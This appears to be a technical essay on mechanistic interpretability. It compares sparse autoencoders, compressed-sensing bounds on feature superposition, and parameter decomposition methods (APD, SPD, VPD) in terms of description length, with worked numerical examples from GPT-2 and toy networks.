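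The premise may hold in language models too. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) describe activations with quadratic functions instead of directions and find multi-dimensional shapes throughout the models they study. Latents that combine several directions also reduced reconstruction error. They argue that comparing kinds of features by description length requires a class of models whose own length is well defined without reference to the data, a requirement that SAE work tends to skip. They propose polynomials as that class.

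### Which errors count

The DINOv3 floors assume that rounding error and featurizer error are comparable at the same R². But rounding spreads its error fairly evenly over the activation, while a featurizer's error is whatever its dictionary missed, so an R² of 0.8 may be harmless with rounding and harmful with a featurizer.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses a small example to prove that two reconstructions with equal squared error and equal L0 can preserve different information. The activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes only the first, stretching it to (1.5, 0), and the other changes only the second, stretching it to (0, 1.5). Both use one feature per activation and have a squared error of 0.25. A linear readout, with a penalty on large weights, is then refit to each reconstruction. With the first reconstruction, predictions of a target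 that singles out the first activation shift by 0.037 in squared error, while predictions of a target that singles out the second don't change. With the second reconstruction, these results are reversed.

Deshpande added a penalty on such shifts to the ordinary loss and trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. The penalty reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6–11.4% at practically the same squared error. The two kinds of SAE had the same width and nearly the same L0 (about 30.7 and 31.1), so their description lengths would be within a couple of percent of each other, and they would be almost indistinguishable under a squared-error tolerance.

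Neither kind of SAE is clearly better. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the new SAEs disturbed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than the ordinary SAEs did. But on a task that requires choosing which of two names completes a sentence, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. In a separate pair of SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M, the penalty did not help probes restricted to a few features.

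Readout distortion can't fully replace squared error. Rotating every activation in the same way would leave refitted readouts working as well as before, but the rest of the network, whose weights stay fixed, would no longer work. The network's own loss is probably the best measure for explaining what the network does, while readouts are suited to finding out what information the activations contain.

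### How many features fit

A short description with a small error may still use different features from the ones the network stored. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which the stored features can be recovered. Suppose an activation is x = Az, where z has n entries, at most k of them nonzero, and A has d rows. For suitable matrices A, including random ones with high probability, a decoder can exactly recover every such z if d is at least a constant times k log(n/k). It does this by finding the solution of Az = x with the smallest sum of absolute values. This bound is closely related to the length of the support code, since the natural logarithm of C(n, k) is roughly k ln(n/k) + k, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of bits it takes to name the active features.

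*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, used this to limit superposition. Their small networks squeeze a list of features f into x = Wf and rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀx + b). Compressed-sensing decoders are in principle much more powerful than that single layer, so whatever defeats them should defeat the toy network too. Let S be the share of features that are zero on a typical input. Then k = (1 − S)n and n/k = 1/(1 − S), and the number of dimensions m must be at least of the order of

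n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S)).

For a fixed S, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to m, though a high S makes the proportion large. The bound allows exponentially many features only if k stays fixed as n grows. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with natural logarithms and a constant of one, it would allow about 8.8 million features if k stayed at 65, but only about 50,000 if the active share stayed at 65 in 25,000.

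The GPT-2 SAE needs 65 × ln(25,000/65), or about 387 dimensions, roughly half of what the layer has. But a constant factor of two would raise this to 774, more than the layer has. The 65 and 25,000 also describe a trained SAE, and the network itself may have quite different numbers of active and total features.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish features that the network stores as directions from features that a fixed linear readout can retrieve. When k of n features are active, the readout for one also picks up a little of every other active feature, and in the worst case these contributions all have the same sign. To keep their sum small, each must be smaller than about 1/k. Garg and colleagues prove that k² log n dimensions are enough for this, up to a constant factor, and that nearly as many are necessary. Adding a bias and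 an activation function to the readout barely reduces the number needed.

The table gives the requirement for three claims that are easy to run together. The last two rows leave out unknown constants.

| Claim | Dimensions needed | 65 of 25,000 active | 100 of 1,000,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation determines its features | 2k | 130 | 200 |
| A practical decoder can find them | k ln(n/k) | 387 | 921 |
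| A linear readout gets them all nearly right | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | 6,024 | 20,000 |

The first row holds for exact numbers and a dictionary in general position, but finding the features might mean trying about 2⁶⁴⁷ supports. The example in the right-hand column comes from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a typical hidden size of 4,096 is well above the 920 or so dimensions and far below the 20,000.

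Both numbers in the last row extrapolate Garg and colleagues' lower bound beyond what their theorem covers. They prove the bound only for error tolerances above k^1.5 × √(5/n), which is 7.4 for the GPT-2 case and 2.2 for the other. Their features have strengths between −1 and 1, so a readout that always outputs zero already meets any tolerance of 1 or more.

The worst case is also rare. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that when the directions are random, interference mostly cancels, and a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for any one set of active features with high probability. But the constants are large. For the GPT-2 case, with no noise, errors of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 8,000 dimensions. Fewer may be enough, but a rough estimate also suggests that 768 are too few.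 With 65 random directions active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions, an inactive feature typically reads about 0.3, but the largest of 25,000 such readings would be around 1.2, above the 1 expected of an active feature.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

Older sparse-coding methods search for the best coefficients for each activation separately. An SAE instead computes coefficients in a single pass through its encoder, and the accuracy this loses is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

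O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that it can't be zero for an ordinary SAE encoder with more features than dimensions, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The argument goes as follows:

1. Present the n features one at a time and write down what the encoder reads for each feature before its ReLU. Each feature must read its own strength, and all the others must read zero or less, so that the ReLU removes them.
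2. Present two features together. The encoder is linear up to this point, so each reading is now the feature's own strength plus crosstalk from the other. Both must still come out right, so the crosstalk has to be exactly zero.
3. Repeat this for every pair. The table of readings is then zero off the diagonal and has rank n. But every reading came through an activation with fewer than n dimensions, so the rank must be below n, which is a contradiction.

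The three directions at 120 degrees in the first section are a small example of this limit. When two features were present, the encoder found the right two but gave each half its true strength. The theorem rules out only exact recovery of every possible sparse code in one pass. An SAE can still be approximately right on most inputs, and the theorem doesn't apply to encoders that take several steps.

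The encoder isn't part of the message, so improving it adds no bits, and a dictionary that looks wasteful may just have a poor encoder. On layer 9 of GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the usual encoder with one that has a hidden layer. The average number of active features fell from 35.7 to 31.1, and the normalised error fell from 0.061 to 0.055. At about 21 bits per feature, that shortens the message by about 95 bits per token. The features were also easier to describe. A language model's explanations predicted when they fired with a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. The dictionary was trained together with the new encoder, so some of the improvement may come from a better dictionary.

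Later experiments suggest that it doesn't. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary and searched for the best coefficients for each synthetic activation, but this did not close the gap on new combinations of features. The same search with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly, so the SAE had learned the wrong directions. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a step-by-step search chose about 82% of the same features as the trained encoder in one setting, and refitting their strengths improved the relative error by only 0.024. For an ordinary dense dictionary, the search ran about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

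Training the dictionary together with an iterative encoder looks more promising, but the results are uneven. Matching pursuit picks the best-fitting feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what remains. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that SAEs built this way reconstruct Gemma-2-2B's activations better than one-pass SAEs but do worse when a probe may use only a few features. Vompa compared several encoders on the language model Qwen3-4B, each with 32 active features. All of them explained between 99.88% and 99.90% of the variance, but putting the reconstructions back into the model raised its loss by 0.041 with matching pursuit, 0.100 with a one-pass TopK encoder and 0.132 with sixteen rounds of another iterative method.

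## Description length applied to a network's weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a network's activations, not the weights that compute them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that short descriptions of activations may never lead to a short description of the weights. Sparse features in successive layers can be densely connected because SAE training doesn't discourage it, and feature splitting adds more connections with every new feature. Even if a layer only applies a linear map, a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input) can keep finding narrower features as its dictionary grows, so the description gets longer even though the layer's computation is simple.

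Braun and colleagues instead used parameter decomposition, which writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Each component can span several layers. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in many layers and still correspond to a single component. Removing that component should make no difference on inputs unrelated to the sky.

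### What an active component costs

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) starts from a code for the components that a network uses on an input x. In the simplest case, each component is a rank-one matrix, which reads a single direction from a layer's input and writes a single direction to its output. Each of the C components has an attribution, an estimate of how much it affects the network's output on x. Sending all the attributions at α bits each takes Cα bits. If most of them are zero, sending only the nonzero ones, each with an index that identifies its component, takes fewer bits. The code then uses log₂ C + α bits per active component, which has the same form as the bound that Ayonrinde and colleagues used for SAE features.

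Components can also have a higher rank. A rank-two matrix amounts to two rank-one matrices that always act together, so they can share an index but still need two attributions. The general cost is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)), summed over the active components P_c,

where the rank is the total over all the weight matrices that a component touches. The sum splits into log₂ C times the number of active components, which Braun and colleagues call minimality, and α times their total rank, which they call simplicity. They add a separate faithfulness term, the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of all the components.

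This cost implies a rule for when to merge two parts. Suppose two rank-one parts are each active on a fraction f of inputs, and both are active on a fraction q. As separate components they cost 2f(log₂ C + α) bits per input on average. Merged, they form a rank-two component that is active on 2f − q of inputs and costs (2f − q)(log₂ C + 2α). Merging is therefore cheaper when

q/f > 2α/(log₂ C + 2α).

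With C = 1,024 and α = 5, the threshold is one half. If each part is active on 10% of inputs, keeping the parts separate takes 3 bits per input. Merging them takes 2.8 bits if both are active on 6% of inputs and 3.2 bits if both are active on 4%.

The threshold depends heavily on α. It is 0.09 for α = 0.5 and 0.91 for α = 50. In the derivation, α is the precision of an attribution, but Braun and colleagues treat it as a setting that controls how finely the method divides the network. The formula alone therefore can't determine whether two parts belong to one mechanism, because the researcher chooses α.

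Like L0, the number of active components and their rank cannot be minimised directly by gradient descent, so APD uses substitutes. It estimates each component's attribution from gradients, keeps the k components with the largest attributions, and trains these to reproduce the network's output. To keep the rank low, it penalises a sum of small powers of each matrix's singular values.

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. Two came from *Toy Models of Superposition*. One represented 5 features in 2 dimensions, and the other represented 40 features in 10. Each column of the weight matrix serves one feature, so APD should find one component per column. The components' directions matched the columns' with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but their magnitudes were only about 0.89 and 0.94 times the columns'. Singular value decomposition,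 a standard way to break up a matrix, could have found at most 2 and 10 components. Another network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons.

These results took a lot of tuning. The smallest network needed a change to the attributions that didn't help elsewhere. For a hand-written network that computed four functions, small changes in the settings produced very different decompositions, and the paper describes its published example as cherry-picked. Each component was also as large as the whole network, so the method required far too much computation for language models.

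### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A decomposition can have a very short description and still be useless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) shows this with a lookup table. Each training input gets its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that input by itself and counts as active only there. A final component, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of all the others, never counts as active. The components add up to the weights exactly, and each training input needs only one of them. With a million inputs, specifying which one takes 20 bits. But one could build this table without looking inside the network, and it would fail on new inputs.

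Counting the bits in the dictionary would exclude this table, just as it excluded the SAE dictionary with a column for every activation. It would not exclude a smaller version in the APD paper, which consists of expert networks for different tasks plus a remainder. The experts are unrelated to the target network's own mechanisms, but the bits needed to store a few of them are negligible over a large data set.

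A stricter definition of "inactive" excludes both. It counts a component as inactive on an input only if removing it wholly or partly, in any combination with other inactive components, leaves the output unchanged. For example, if a network has a single weight of 3 and two training inputs, the lookup table consists of 3, 3 and a remainder of −3. On the first input, the first component alone gives the correct weight, and so do all three together, but the first two without the remainder give 6. The second component can't count as inactive on that input, so the description gets longer.

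This requirement also makes explanations of single inputs easier to combine. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together must account for the outputs on both. This property is much like independent additivity for SAE features, except that here researchers can test it by running the network.

APD only approximated this condition through its attributions, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trained on it directly. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which saves memory and removes the need for a simplicity term. Small networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same, while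 a penalty pushes g towards zero. SPD doesn't require choosing k in advance. On the two superposition networks, the directions matched to three decimal places and the magnitudes were within about 1%. The paper left open how to group subcomponents into larger components.

SPD also overturned one of APD's results. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k. But APD's description-length formula would have favoured the split anyway, because when one function is active, it counts one unit of rank in the output matrix for the split and fifty for the block. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set SPD's penalty on importance too high, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly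 one part per function, and the reconstruction got worse. The ablation test was therefore needed to rule out the split, since description length alone favoured it.

### Decomposing a language model

Random ablations rarely find the most damaging combination, so the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the ablations of inactive subcomponents that most damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (about 28 million parameters) into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 of these were alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, the model used 205 of the live subcomponents, about 2%, at each token position.

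If every set of 205 subcomponents is equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 1,440 bits per position for the whole network. But the distortion is considerable. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss it had after about 12% of its training. With all subcomponents switched on, the loss is 2.72.

Those 1,440 bits don't include the subcomponents themselves. The live ones contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, so they may well take more space than the weights they replace. The published dimensions of the network that predicts their importance imply about 539 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. Like an SAE's encoder, this network isn't part of the message, but it or some other method is needed to find out which subcomponents a new input uses.

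How well the decomposition withstands ablation depends on how hard the optimiser searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage using KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated model's predictions match the original's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 possible tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

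Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. In a network with superposition, the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the computation. Suppose 500 of them each contribute 0.01 and another 500 each contribute −0.01. Together they cancel, and removing a random selection would leave only a small remainder, but an optimiser could remove all the negative ones and leave a total of 5. Requiring robustness even to that choice would force the description to list circuits that barely matter. To make such fine-tuning harder, they require the optimiser to use the same ablation settings for every text in a batch. The figures in the table come from this restricted search over 128 texts, so noise in individual inputs is unlikely to explain the failure at 320 steps.

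They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people would actually perform when studying or editing the model, and requiring robustness to those. That seems sensible for editing, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to combine many small explanations into an account of the whole network, since nobody knows in advance which combinations that will involve.

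### Transcoders and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing the neuron blocks in all four layers at once. VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, whether they counted parts per weight matrix, parts per layer or total parameters in use. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to reproduce the activations at each layer. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its advantage. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, and VPD raised it by about 0.42.

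VPD was much steadier, though. It raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether each replaced layer received the original activations or the output of earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's output. This is fairly good evidence that they had learned to do well in one set-up and weren't copying what each layer does. The methods were about equally readable: a language model asked to spot the odd text out did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

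The ablation requirement should also prevent feature splitting. If VPD replaced one subcomponent with many narrow versions, each for a few inputs, switching on the supposedly inactive versions would make the layer's output too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. (The figure of 9,972 uses a different definition of "alive", based on average importance.)

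They also looked for split features directly, by counting how many features in a small dictionary had more than one close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a large one. The share was 57% for one kind of transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. This test is weaker than it looks, because when they ran VPD again with a different random seed, the average subcomponent's best match in output direction had a similarity of only 0.48. Many subcomponents probably had no close match at all, let alone two. The best-matching transcoders scored 0.81 on the same measure. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case a method that looks for the shortest one will not always return the same parts.

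### Paying for precision at every use

Some of VPD's rank-one subcomponents seemed to take part in one computation when their input was strongly positive and in an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two would not reduce the number of active subcomponents, because one half or the other would be active whenever the original was. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use f, roughly as f log₂ f.

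They justify the logarithm by the precision that the weights need. Storing a subcomponent's weights with b bits each shifts them by an amount δ proportional to 2^−b. They assume that this shift does harm only where the subcomponent is in use, so that the total harm over N uses is N times some function of δ. For small shifts, that function is roughly a constant times δ^m. Keeping the total below a fixed limit then requires

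b > (1/m) log₂ N + a constant.

So the more often the network uses a subcomponent, the more precise that subcomponent's weights must be. Since the divergence is smallest when there is no shift, m should be 2. The precision is then ½ log₂ N bits, as for the biased coin in the first section.

But they multiply this precision by the number of uses, whereas a two-part code would count it only once, as part of the dictionary. This difference can reverse the ranking of two decompositions. The table compares one subcomponent that is active 1,024 times with two that are active 512 times each, with m = 2 and the constants omitted.

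| When the precision is paid for | One subcomponent, bits per weight | Two subcomponents, bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5 | 9 |
| At every use | 5,120 | 4,608 |

Counting a subcomponent's description length at every use favours the split, while counting it once weighs against the split. Counting it at every use would make sense for a reader who received the relevant weights afresh for each input. Such a reader would need the output to be right only on that input, so the network's use of the subcomponent elsewhere would be no reason to send more exact weights. The penalty therefore doesn't measure the length of any single message, because it combines a logarithm suited to a dictionary shared by many inputs with a multiplication suited to separate messages.

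The penalty may still be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they chose its form largely by trial and error, and that when it is too weak, training produces fewer subcomponents, and their meanings are more mixed. In their setup, it penalizes each use of a subcomponent active at all 32,768 positions of a batch about 2.4 times as heavily as each use of one active at 31 positions.

### Grouping the subcomponents

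Since each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be put together afterwards. VPD does this by minimising a description length. A group counts as active when any of its members is. If there are k groups, and group i is active s_i times and has total rank r_i, the cost is

Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i).

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It repeatedly merges a pair of groups, usually one of the few pairs that save the most bits, until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the description length. The formula for the description length is the same as APD's, and the VPD paper's condition for merging two equally frequent parts is algebraically the same as the one above.

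The two terms now have a different justification. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of recipient. One receives descriptions for a whole data set and already has the dictionary, so each active group needs only an index. The other receives the description of a single input and needs the weights of the active groups themselves, so description length rises with rank. α sets how much the second recipient matters. If α were the actual number of bits in a rank-one matrix, almost nothing would merge. A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 3,800 free parameters, or about 31,000 bits at 8 bits each, whereas an index into 10,000 groups takes 13 bits. Two such subcomponents would merge only if they coincided more than 99.9% of the time.

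They did not tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, because they found most single subcomponents readable enough. The procedure also detects only subcomponents that are active at the same token position. It can therefore miss mechanisms in attention, which moves information between positions, because one half of a mechanism may act on an earlier word and the other half on a later one.

### Weights and computation

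Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own method. They want a short description of the computation, including what happens when signals from several subcomponents combine at a neuron and pass through its nonlinear function. VPD shortens the description of the weights involved, which they call "merely a proxy measure". They traced how strongly subcomponents influence one another on particular inputs, but a trace doesn't give the function connecting them, so nobody could use it to compute the model's output without the model.

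The description length of a network's weights can be a poor measure of how simple its computation is. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of an SPD toy network that compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions. SPD correctly split this matrix into ten rank-one subcomponents, nearly all of which are necessary on every input. The matrix's weights therefore take one of the longest descriptions of any part of the network, although the matrix only copies its input. Description length can also understate complexity, since a rank-one subcomponent counts as a single unit whether it feeds one neuron or fifty whose outputs combine in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they consider finding one an open problem.
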